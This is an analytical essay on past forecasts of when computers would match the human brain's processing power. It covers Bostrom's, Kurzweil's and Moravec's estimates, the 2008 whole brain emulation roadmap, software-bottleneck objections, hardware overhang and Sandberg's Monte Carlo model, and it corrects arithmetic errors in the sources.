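Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied four round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and relabeled the bits as operations, which assumes that handling one bit takes one operation. The four inputs are also rough. Robert Freitas made the same kind of estimate in 1996 with a tenth as many neurons, a fifth as many synapses per neuron and a tenth of the firing rate. He got 10¹⁴ bits per second, the same number as Moravec's.

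Bostrom thought the true requirement could not be much above 10¹⁷ and might be far below it. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a computer might do the same work with fewer signals. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴, scaled up from the retina, as the lower bound. He expected the retina to be, if anything, less wasteful than the cortex, because evolution has had more opportunity to perfect simple tasks like finding edges.

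In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom assumed that this speed would double every 12 or 18 months. He concluded that the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound of his brain estimate between 2004 and 2008, and the upper bound in 2015 or 2024. The dates for the upper bound match its unrounded value of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, while the rounded value of 10¹⁷ would give about 2014 and 2022. He allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get machines of the same power.

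These dates are for machines costing tens of millions of dollars, so they are not directly comparable with Moravec's date for a $1,000 computer. But at Bostrom's growth rates, a thousandfold larger estimate of the brain's computing power adds ten to fifteen years, which would move Moravec's $1,000 machine from the 2020s to the 2030s or early 2040s.

Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or roughly 2012, but both of his dates for the upper bound are later than that. He wrote that forecasters looking further ahead would have to study what is physically feasible, but this would not show when anyone will build it.

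He also noticed a problem with the lower bound. Programmers might have to simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron and study the result before they could write Moravec's efficient programs. The first brain-equivalent system would then need about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the more efficient version would come later. This is a good reason not to use Moravec's figure to predict when the first such system will arrive, unless somebody learns to write those programs another way.

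In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure within the predicted years, but no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

The same postscript raised the possible requirement again, based on the Blue Brain project in Switzerland. The project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail and in real time on a machine running at 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That figure is correct for 10 billion neurons, but with the 100 billion he had used in 1998 it would be 2 × 10²⁰, about a thousand times his original upper bound. He expected a successful simulation to give hard evidence of how much computing would be sufficient, though it would not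 show that a brain needs that much.

### Kurzweil's two figures

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. Four years later he separated two purposes. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what every region of the brain does. For simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection he gave a larger figure:

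10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

Kurzweil's dates use the smaller figure. In *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine* (2007), he defended this choice by comparing the brain to the pancreas. A model of what the pancreas does is simpler than a model of one of its cells, and he argued that regions of the brain are likewise simpler to describe than the neurons in them. The simpler model works for the pancreas because doctors know what an artificial pancreas has to do, but researchers would first have to discover what most of the brain does.

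Kurzweil's formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The growth accelerates because the formula has an exponent within its exponent. It gives 10¹⁶ in 2023, 10¹⁹ in 2031 or 2032, and 10²⁶, his figure for all human brains, in 2049. Simulating neurons in detail, which raises the requirement from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹, therefore delays his date by less than nine years.

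If the growth rate stayed at its 2005 value rather than rising, computing per dollar would still double about every fourteen months. One brain for $1,000 would arrive in about 2025 at the lower level of detail and 2036 at the higher one, while all human brains for $1,000 would slip from 2049 to about 2063. The prediction for a single brain therefore hardly depends on accelerating growth.

Another assumption matters more for the date of the single brain. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil stated that his figures from 2000 onwards were for the kind of calculation used in neural networks, which he assumed was at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary computing. He estimated that this difference was worth about six years. The 2005 appendix uses the same formula, so his 2023 date is not a prediction about the speed of ordinary processors.

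He also applied his own curve inconsistently. The 2001 essay gives both 2023 and "around 2020" for the same $1,000 machine. In the 2007 talk he expected $1,000 to buy a thousand times the brain's 10¹⁶ in 2029, but his formula gives about 120 times for that year.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for the "singularity", is based on the total computing power the world produces each year, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, a year's production would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Kurzweil chose the later date because he thought the earlier expansion would not be profound enough. AI Impacts found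 no clear reason for this and suggested that a factor of a billion makes some sense only as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. The 2045 date therefore doesn't help to settle when hardware becomes sufficient, which on Kurzweil's own figures happens decades earlier.

### How much the chemistry adds

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Thagard (2002) objected that both Kurzweil and Moravec had counted the wrong parts. A cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and many of them act as switches that process signals. Hormones let a neuron affect cells far beyond those it connects to. Thagard suggested treating each protein as a small processor and supposing that one neuron can influence a million others through hormones, which gave him an estimate of 10²³ calculations per second.

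Thagard's arithmetic is wrong. He multiplied a billion proteins by 100 billion neurons and wrote 10¹⁷, but the product is 10²⁰, so his assumptions lead to 10²⁶. The calculation also cannot give a number of operations per second, because it includes the numbers of proteins and connections but no estimate of how often they act.

Thagard's evidence that chemistry affects thinking is much better than his estimate of the brain's total computing power. He describes chemical signals that change how readily neurons fire, and drugs that alter mood and decisions by acting on those signals. But signals that are important to the brain can still take little computation to simulate. Some last for hours or days, so a program would rarely need to update them. Bostrom had already argued that the brain's balance of signalling chemicals, though crucial, contains very little information compared with its pattern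 of synapses. His argument is convincing for a hormone that reaches a whole region at once, which a program could represent with a few numbers, but less so for chemical reactions inside individual synapses, because there are so many synapses.

### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom organised the disagreement by asking what a copy of the brain would have to include. Their roadmap on whole brain emulation came out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that causes them.

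To emulate a brain, builders need a list of its parts, the connections between them and the rules by which each part responds, but they do not have to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Moravec's programmers must know what a piece of brain does before they can write an efficient replacement. Emulation uses extra computing in place of some of this knowledge, which is one reason its figures are so much higher.

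The method works only if details below some scale can be left out. Someone who emulates an old computer can copy what happens to the bits and ignore the electric currents, because the currents affect the program only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. If the brain has no such scale, because events inside molecules keep changing what larger parts do, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

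They list eleven levels. The first three describe the brain by its functions, its regions or the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4, the spiking neural network, represents individual neurons, their firing and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks voltages, currents and the channels that let charged particles through the membrane. Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of small molecules in every compartment. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins and their arrangement in the cell, level 10 models single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum effects.

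In an informal poll at the workshop, the experts roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6, but they had no working emulation to check this guess against. Two people hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought that the first emulations might have to include some elements from levels 8 and 9.

Some evidence suggests that a simple neuron model can need far less computation than a detailed one. Eugene Izhikevich compared how many operations different models need for each millisecond of activity, and how many of about twenty features of real firing they can reproduce. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the membrane's electrical behaviour, needed 1,200 operations and reproduced 19 features. Izhikevich's own model needed 13 operations and reproduced 21. However, his model does not represent the underlying biophysics, and the comparison covers only the cell body, not the branches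 where neurons receive their inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computation in those branches might be a reason why a neuron cannot be reduced to a single point.

### The table for a $1 million machine

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing needed at each level and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. They gave one date for commodity computers (ordinary commercial machines) and another for supercomputers. The last column below gives supercomputer dates recalculated from their formula, because the printed dates do not match the $1 million price.

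| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend, as printed | Supercomputer trend, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6: metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The supercomputer formula starts from 10.26 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 and rises tenfold every 3.7 years. A budget of $1 million buys about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2008, a factor of 10⁵ below level 4. Growth at that rate reaches level 4 after 18.5 years, in 2026. The printed date of 2019 and the other two supercomputer dates are correct for a $100 million machine, but the commodity dates match a budget of $1 million.

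As printed, the supercomputer trend reaches all three levels before 2050, and the commodity trend reaches only the first. After the correction, a $1 million supercomputer reaches the third level about two years after 2050. Two years is a small difference in a forecast this rough, but it leaves no margin for the claim that the faster trend reaches every likely level before 2050.

A budget of $1 billion moves the recalculated supercomputer dates earlier, to about 2015, 2030 and 2041, all before 2050. The commodity dates become 2023, 2049 and 2068, so on this slower trend even a billion-dollar project could not run a level 6 emulation by mid-century.

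The processing figures also contain errors. The level 4 estimate uses 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸. Correcting this moves the $1 million dates for level 4 to 2030 on the faster trend and 2049 on the slower one, both still before 2050.

At level 5, Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond, applied to each of 10¹⁵ compartments, gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table's figure is 10²² because it counts about a thousand operations for each 0.1-millisecond step. An appendix to the same roadmap gives only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in the same number of compartments, apparently because it counts 1,200 operations per second instead of per millisecond.

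The roadmap describes a real simulation that helps to choose between these numbers. In 2006 researchers used an IBM Blue Gene computer to simulate 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. The computer had a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so a real-time simulation would have required about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Most of the computation was for the synapses, and scaling up to 10¹⁵ of them gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is close to the table's level 5 and thousands of times more than the appendix's figure. Better software could lower the estimate, because the program did not use all of the computer's nominal speed.

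### How Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the two trends

For commodity computers, Sandberg and Bostrom used a long series of prices and speeds collected by John McCallum. They adjusted the prices to 2007 dollars, fitted an exponential curve, and found that instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly than instruction speed, so they lengthened the period to about 6.4 years.

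The pace varied within the series. Curves fitted to separate twenty-year stretches gave tenfold gains in about 4.4, 8.7 or 3.5 years. The slowest stretch was in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because manufacturers were selling cheap home computers with weak processors. Direct measurements of floating-point performance per dollar, from fewer machines, gave a tenfold gain in 7.7 years. At that rate, a $1 million commodity computer would reach the printed level 4 figure in about 2050 instead of 2042.

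The supercomputer trend comes from the Top500, a regular ranking of the world's fastest machines. Between 1993 and 2008, their speed on a standard test rose tenfold every 3.7 years. The list contains no prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom converted speed into dollars using a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which had just reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost around $100 million. They assumed that computing per dollar would grow as fast as the speed of the top machines had.

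This is the weakest step in the hardware forecast. A supercomputer can become faster because its parts improve or because its owner buys more of them, and only the first makes computing cheaper. The paper attributes the faster growth to the rising number of processors in each machine. If the cost of leading machines was also rising, 3.7 years is too short. The paper warns that limits on energy, cooling and space might soon slow the addition of processors, and it puts the uncertainty in supercomputer price-performance at a factor of ten or more at any given time. The commodity trend has a longer record and uses actual prices, so it is the better guide to price-performance, though it could be too slow if ordinary computers also began to use many processors at once.

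The choice of hardware trend affects the forecast date about as much as the choice of how much biological detail to emulate. For a $1 million level 5 emulation, the two trends give dates 27 years apart after the correction. Going from level 4 to level 5 adds 15 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 on the commodity trend. A forecaster who is confident about 2050 therefore needs a view on both the trend and the level of detail. By 2050, models of spiking neurons are affordable on either trend, but detailed electrical models are affordable only on the faster one. Chemical models are not affordable at $1 million by then on either trend.

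Both trends also had to last for decades. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to limit large parallel machines built with existing technology to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. Level 4 is within that range and the printed figures for levels 5 and 6 are above it, so the later dates depend on engineers finding better technology.

### Memory, and what held emulation back

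Processing speed was the main hardware problem in these forecasts. Bostrom argued in 1998 that memory would probably be no harder to supply than speed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes and level 5 needs 10,000, and that $1 million would buy either amount by 2019. Level 6 needs a million terabytes, which they expected the same sum to buy in 2029. Each date is earlier than the corresponding one for processing.

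But a computer also has to move data between memory and processor. In the roadmap's data, memory per dollar rose tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access became ten times faster only about every 19 years. The roadmap suggested that this might force designers to use many processors, each with its own memory. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reported that memory capacity and the links between processors had replaced processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain. A date based on FLOP/s alone can therefore be too early even when the estimate of the brain's processing power is right.

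Forecasts for smaller brains can be tested sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a mouse has a thousandth as many synapses as a person, and expected affordable mouse emulations 11 to 19 years before human ones. Subtracting these years from the $1 million dates for level 4 puts mouse emulation at about 2015 on the recalculated supercomputer trend and 2023 on the commodity trend. Yet in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues were still recommending validated emulations of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies as a step before large mammalian projects. They considered the shortage of data a more fundamental problem than hardware. Very few datasets record both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain, and those that do often lack the molecular information needed to set the model's parameters. Researchers also still did not know which biological details a faithful emulation requires, so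 they could not choose between the estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

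## The objection that software is the limit, 1993 to 2016

Besides fast hardware, brain emulation needs data that nobody has collected, and other kinds of AI need programs that have yet to be written. Critics of the hardware forecasts have usually focused on the need for programs. They could accept that computers would become fast enough and still deny that anyone could predict from this when machines would think.

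In 2010 Sandberg and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, restated the forecasts as an argument with separate steps. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed versions of it to Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades cheap computers will have more processing power than a human brain.
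2. Once such computers are cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI, and then superhuman AI, within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Subtracting two decades for software from 2060 gives a hardware date of about 2040. Sandberg used the same hardware date in a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), but allowed thirty years for software. Neither the twenty-year nor the thirty-year figure can be derived from the hardware trend.

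Another premise of the summary is that human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the reasoning. A machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can, so if people designed it, it could design something better than itself.

Sandberg found the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and the explosion premise moderately so. Critics usually attacked the software premise, and he named Chalmers, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter among them. They objected that having a very fast computer doesn't mean anyone knows how to run an AI on it.

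### Vinge's forecast and his second thoughts

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would follow it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

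Vinge relied largely on the hardware trend. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence is almost the same as this range for hardware alone, so at the late end it leaves no time to develop the software after the hardware arrives.

Yet Vinge wrote that devising the software would probably be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. On that view, he should have added some years to the hardware date, but he doesn't seem to have done so.

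In 2003 Vinge added comments to the essay, which appear in a reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013). He still thought his dates were reasonable. But the reprint also has a new paragraph on what he considered the strongest argument against the singularity, which was missing from the 1993 text. According to this argument, people might build computers with enough raw power but never manage to organise the parts so that they behaved intelligently. Software projects would keep growing until engineers could no longer cope with them.

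He offered a half-serious law for such a world, in which the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power:

E = c × log₂(H)

Here E is the software's effectiveness, H is the power of the hardware and c is a constant. Every doubling of H adds c to E. If hardware improved exponentially, the software's effectiveness would improve only linearly, and a millionfold gain in hardware would add only about 20c to E.

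### Lanier's laptop

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, had already made the objection at greater length. He accepted the hardware trend and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he considered it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers did not write much better software as computers got faster.

His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour, but in 2000, on a far better laptop, he had to leave it running overnight.

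This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If speed doubles every year and a half, as Lanier assumed, processors became about a hundred times faster in those ten years. If the overnight run took eight hours and processor speed determined its length, the program was doing about 800 times as much computation as before. Lanier partly explains why. Disks had grown, and doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time a computer needs to solve it. Disks had also grown faster than the connections that carried their data. The laptop example shows that larger jobs can use up the gains from hardware, but not that programmers had made no progress.

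Lanier's argument about "brittleness" is better. Software "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a whole program, and large programs fill up with old code that every new part has to fit. He also doubted that programs could get round the problem by evolving. In every example he knew, the parts of a system that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these difficulties without unforeseen intellectual achievements.

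He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. These exceptions matter because both are AI problems, while most of his examples of bad software are operating systems and office programs.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that Lanier had "engineer's pessimism", meaning he was too absorbed in today's difficulties to notice an exponential trend. Kurzweil gave the example of biochemists in 1985, who had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome. Many of them doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. He also pointed to the internet of the mid-1980s, which had tens of thousands of nodes, but their number was doubling every year and would reach tens of millions after a decade.

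Both trends were real, and a yearly doubling does turn a ten-thousandth into the whole in a little over thirteen years. But the biochemists knew they had to repeat the same procedure on the rest of the genome, faster and more cheaply. Kurzweil's examples do not answer Lanier's objection that nobody had the equivalent first ten-thousandth of a mind, or knew what procedure to repeat.

Hofstadter had also thought that human-level AI was not on the horizon. But in a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he called the pace of progress terrifying and said it suggested that everything he used to believe was wrong.

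### Whether faster hardware had improved AI

Shulman and Sandberg spent much of their talk on evidence for the disputed premise. They found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the automatic evolution of new algorithms. Cheap computers had also let researchers use larger datasets and had drawn more clever people into computer science. Still, better software often produced larger improvements than better hardware did. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in the field about twentyfold, but Sandberg did not consider the gain in intelligence equally radical.

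The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Moravec had already answered that AI researchers saw little of this growth before 1990. The premise is also about what happens once human-level hardware is cheap, so it is compatible with decades of weak programs on weak machines. By all the usual brain estimates, such hardware was still not cheap in 2010.

Small brains offer a fairer test of whether software follows hardware. Muehlhauser remarked that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that fended for itself outdoors, found its own energy and cooperated with others to build a home. Part of the difficulty is that a bee's body is also hard to build, and probably few people have been paid to make artificial bees. Even so, if cheap hardware reliably led to matching software within a couple of decades,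 it should have done so first for insects.

Grace (2013) published better measurements in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She collected records from chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, machine learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware had. Hardware therefore accounted for half to two-thirds of the progress in those areas, a larger share than one would expect from Lanier or Sandberg.

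Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. (The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.) Grace attributed roughly half of this gain to hardware, but called the estimates very noisy. In 2008, for example, a Swedish rating list moved to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, and the top rating jumped. But a new version of the program Rybka took the lead at the same time, and ratings also jumped on lists that had not changed their machines.

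In Go, each doubling of computing power added about 100 Elo points, and the gain shrank as the program got stronger. This is close to Vinge's half-serious law. But computers following roughly that law had beaten the world chess champion by 1997. A logarithmic return on hardware therefore does not stop machines from reaching human level, though each further step requires twice as much hardware as the last.

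Grace warned that easily measured skills may improve faster than the ones people care about. Every task in the report also had a clear goal and a known way to start, while the problem the critics described lacked both.

### Serial bottlenecks in research

Sandberg attributed slow progress to serial bottlenecks in AI research, steps that have to happen one after another. AI needs new algorithms, and the important ones are rare. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers also have to design an experiment, run it and wait for the result before they know what to try next.

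Suppose that human-level AI needs ten discoveries, each depending on the one before, and that each takes at least three years however many people are looking for it. The work would then take at least thirty years. Making the field ten times larger would not shorten it, and cheaper hardware would help only if it sped up the individual discoveries. On this view, progress should be slow, intermittent and hard to predict.

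Grace's records fit that picture badly. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over years, though that may only be true of fields where the big discoveries had already been made. Later work treats the bottleneck as a matter of degree. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a term for diminishing returns to parallel labour in its model of AI systems doing AI research.

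Defenders of the hardware argument reply that cheap computing speeds up discovery. Moravec held this view because of his experience with the slow program on his robot vehicle. With enough computing, a program can also search for solutions that nobody knows how to design, as learning programs do when they adjust to examples. Sandberg's own list of benefits, which includes larger datasets and evolved algorithms, supports this reply more than he acknowledged.

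It also blurs the line between the two kinds of progress. Muehlhauser noted that people often credited recent advances in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, to certain algorithms suiting graphics processors built for other purposes. He asked how much of the credit should go to hardware. Paul Christiano later raised the same question about chess, and in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. If many new algorithms exploit machines that did not exist before, then dividing progress into hardware and software understates what hardware contributed.

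This is a good answer to the claim that hardware contributes little. It gives some reason to expect software to follow hardware, but no reason to expect software to do so within twenty years rather than five or sixty.

### Hardware overhang

If the critics are right that software will lag behind hardware, computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and the first human-level AI will appear when far more computing power is available than it needs. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang.

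The size of the overhang follows from the same arithmetic as the forecasts. If a budget buys exactly one brain-equivalent computer today and the software arrives L years later, the budget will by then buy

2^(L/D)

such computers, where D is again the doubling time. With a delay of twenty years, this comes to about 10,000 computers if D is 1.5 years, 256 if it is 2.5 and 32 if it is 4. The owner could run that many copies of the AI at once, or perhaps run fewer of them faster. Anna Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, made the point about speed: if software is the bottleneck, the hardware waiting for it may be able to run AIs far faster than people think.

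Sandberg concluded that if human-level AI arrived late, it would arrive suddenly, and he found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth. If hardware is the limit, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford the computing power. It takes the biggest machine available, which leaves no capacity for extra copies, and at first the intelligence explosion can go no faster than hardware grows. If software is the limit, researchers struggle with it for decades after the hardware is ready, and when they succeed, they can run a large population of AIs almost at once.

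This should worry people who take comfort in a distant date. After decades of disappointment, hardly anyone would be prepared for the breakthrough. There would be little time to make the systems safe, and whoever got there first would have a large advantage and an incentive to cut corners. Sandberg considered slowing down Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. He also considered speeding up brain emulation so that it arrived while hardware was still scarce, but admitted that emulation could have its own overhang if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part.

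The claim that an early arrival would be gentle depends on how much hardware it takes to produce the first AI. Sandberg assumed that a project able to build one would need its whole computer to run it. But in the earlier hypothetical example of a system that learns, developers needed 100,000 brain-equivalent machines to train it in four months, so they could run 100,000 copies the day they finished. Training can therefore leave a large hardware overhang even when the software is not late.

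The conclusion about late arrivals also depends on the unstated assumption that researchers either have human-level software or lack it, and that once they have it, it runs on roughly a brain's worth of computing.

### Trading software for hardware

Grace argued in 2015 that programmers can often get the same behaviour from good software on modest hardware or from poor software on a lot of hardware. She was challenging the usual forecast, which treats brain-equivalent hardware as a minimum and expects AI to arrive when both hardware and software have reached some fixed level.

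Her example was a 2008 comparison of two Go programs, MoGo and FatMan, which both chose moves using simulated games. MoGo was among the best programs of its time and FatMan was much weaker, but FatMan with 1,024 simulations per move played about as well as MoGo with 64. FatMan thus made up for its inferior software by running sixteen times as many simulations. The difference in computing was probably smaller, because each of FatMan's simulations likely took less computation.

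Grace suggested that general intelligence might work the same way. On a graph of hardware against software quality, a curve joins all the combinations that are just good enough for human-level AI, and the brain is one point on it. As hardware and software improve, engineers eventually reach the curve, but there is no particular reason for them to reach it at the brain's position. They will need less hardware than a brain if they are better designers than evolution, and more if they are worse.

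If human programs are s times as efficient as the brain's own, the computing power required falls from B to B/s, and the forecast date moves earlier by D × log₂(s) years, where D is the doubling time in years. With a doubling time of two years, programs a hundred times as efficient as the brain's would bring human-level AI forward by about thirteen years, and programs a hundredth as efficient would delay it by the same amount.

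A machine can outperform people at a task with less computing power than a human brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess with about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec attributed to the brain. One could object that the brain did not evolve to play chess, but Grace answered that it did not obviously evolve to do AI research either, so machines might also take over that work before their hardware matched ours.

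How much this objection weakens the hardware forecasts depends on how much hardware better software can save. If even large improvements in software save only a little, most plausible designs need about as much computing as a brain, and the date of brain-equivalent hardware is a good guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The date is of very little use if small improvements save a lot. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way. She had relevant data only for chess and Go, and concluded that human-level AI was only moderately more likely around the time of human-level hardware than at other times.

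The Go results can't settle whether software is the limit, because MoGo and FatMan both relied on simulated games. Comparing the two programs shows that extra computing can make up for a cruder version of a method that already works. McCarthy and Lanier thought that AI had no such method, and running more simulations doesn't help if programmers don't know what to simulate.

Where the trade-off holds, it weakens Sandberg's argument that a late arrival must be sudden. Researchers with steadily improving software and large computers would first reach human level with an inefficient program that used all the hardware they could afford, so even at a late date they would have little left to run extra copies. The kind of overhang Sandberg feared requires a missing idea that no amount of hardware can replace and that works efficiently almost as soon as somebody finds it.

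### Muehlhauser's assessment in 2016

In the April 2016 revision of his study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser explained why he gave hardware extrapolation so little weight. Estimates of the brain's computing power varied widely, he wrote, and the brain does not work much like a computer. He accepted Grace's point that software and hardware can substitute for each other. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck, and every allowance for software he had seen in a forecast seemed to rest on intuition.

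His main concern was that the hardware trend measures only operations per second, which is just one of the things AI needs. Better algorithms or more suitable chips could matter a great deal without changing that trend much, and he saw no clear way to extend a trend in those. Otherwise he had reason to favour the method, because the hardware trend was well measured. He cited a large review of past technology forecasts, by Mullins, which suggested that extending measured trends usually works better than asking experts.

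The experts' dates were nevertheless close to the hardware dates. In the best survey Muehlhauser knew of, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2050.

Muehlhauser thought the expert survey was not fully independent of Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, which had been widely known for years and might have strongly influenced the experts' answers. He had no direct evidence of this. If he was right, citing both the survey and the forecasts in support of 2050 counts some of the same evidence twice.

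He also suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say ten to fifty years, because a sooner date seems rash when nobody can see a path to it and a later one seems overconfident. Judged by eye, the median of published AI forecasts had moved later by about a year for every year that passed, as this habit would produce. His own 70 per cent interval for the arrival of human-level AI ran from about 10 to 120 years, and he described even that as unstable.

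## Forecasts with the uncertainty put in, 2014 to 2017

Muehlhauser arrived at his interval by judgement. A forecaster can also calculate one by giving each input a spread of values and working out the date for many combinations. Sandberg did this for brain emulation in 2014, and AI Impacts did it for human-level hardware in 2017. Both got ranges of several decades, which depend heavily on choices made before the calculation, such as which curve to fit to past prices.

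### How Sandberg's simulation works

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that a project needs enough computing power, the money to buy it, a way of scanning a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He had no firm estimate for any of these, so his program drew them at random and repeated the exercise 100,000 times. Each scenario goes as follows:

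1. The program chooses how much detail the emulation must include. Its choices centre on level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, the electrical behaviour of neurons, and mostly stay within about one level of it. The level sets the computing power required.
2. It chooses a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It generates a future for the price of computing. From a historical dataset of N machines it draws N at random, allowing repeats, and fits a curve to them. Every draw gives a somewhat different curve.
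4. It finds the year in which the budget buys the required computing power on that curve.
5. It picks a year within the next thirty for the start of serious work on scanning, and adds a development time of ten years, give or take ten.
6. It adds a more uncertain time for the neuroscience, with a standard deviation of thirty years, to the same starting year.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies does:

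T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

If a scenario has the hardware ready in 2045, scanning in 2038 and the neuroscience in 2070, its date is 2070, when the last of the three is ready. This makes the forecast later than a forecast for any one of them. If each technology had an even chance of being ready by 2050, and the three were independent, the chance of having all of them by then would be one in eight.

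For his main result, Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve to Koh and Magee's data on computing per dollar, which start with nineteenth-century mechanical calculators. Brain emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the successful scenarios, and the middle half of the arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent were before 2040. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56 per cent of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

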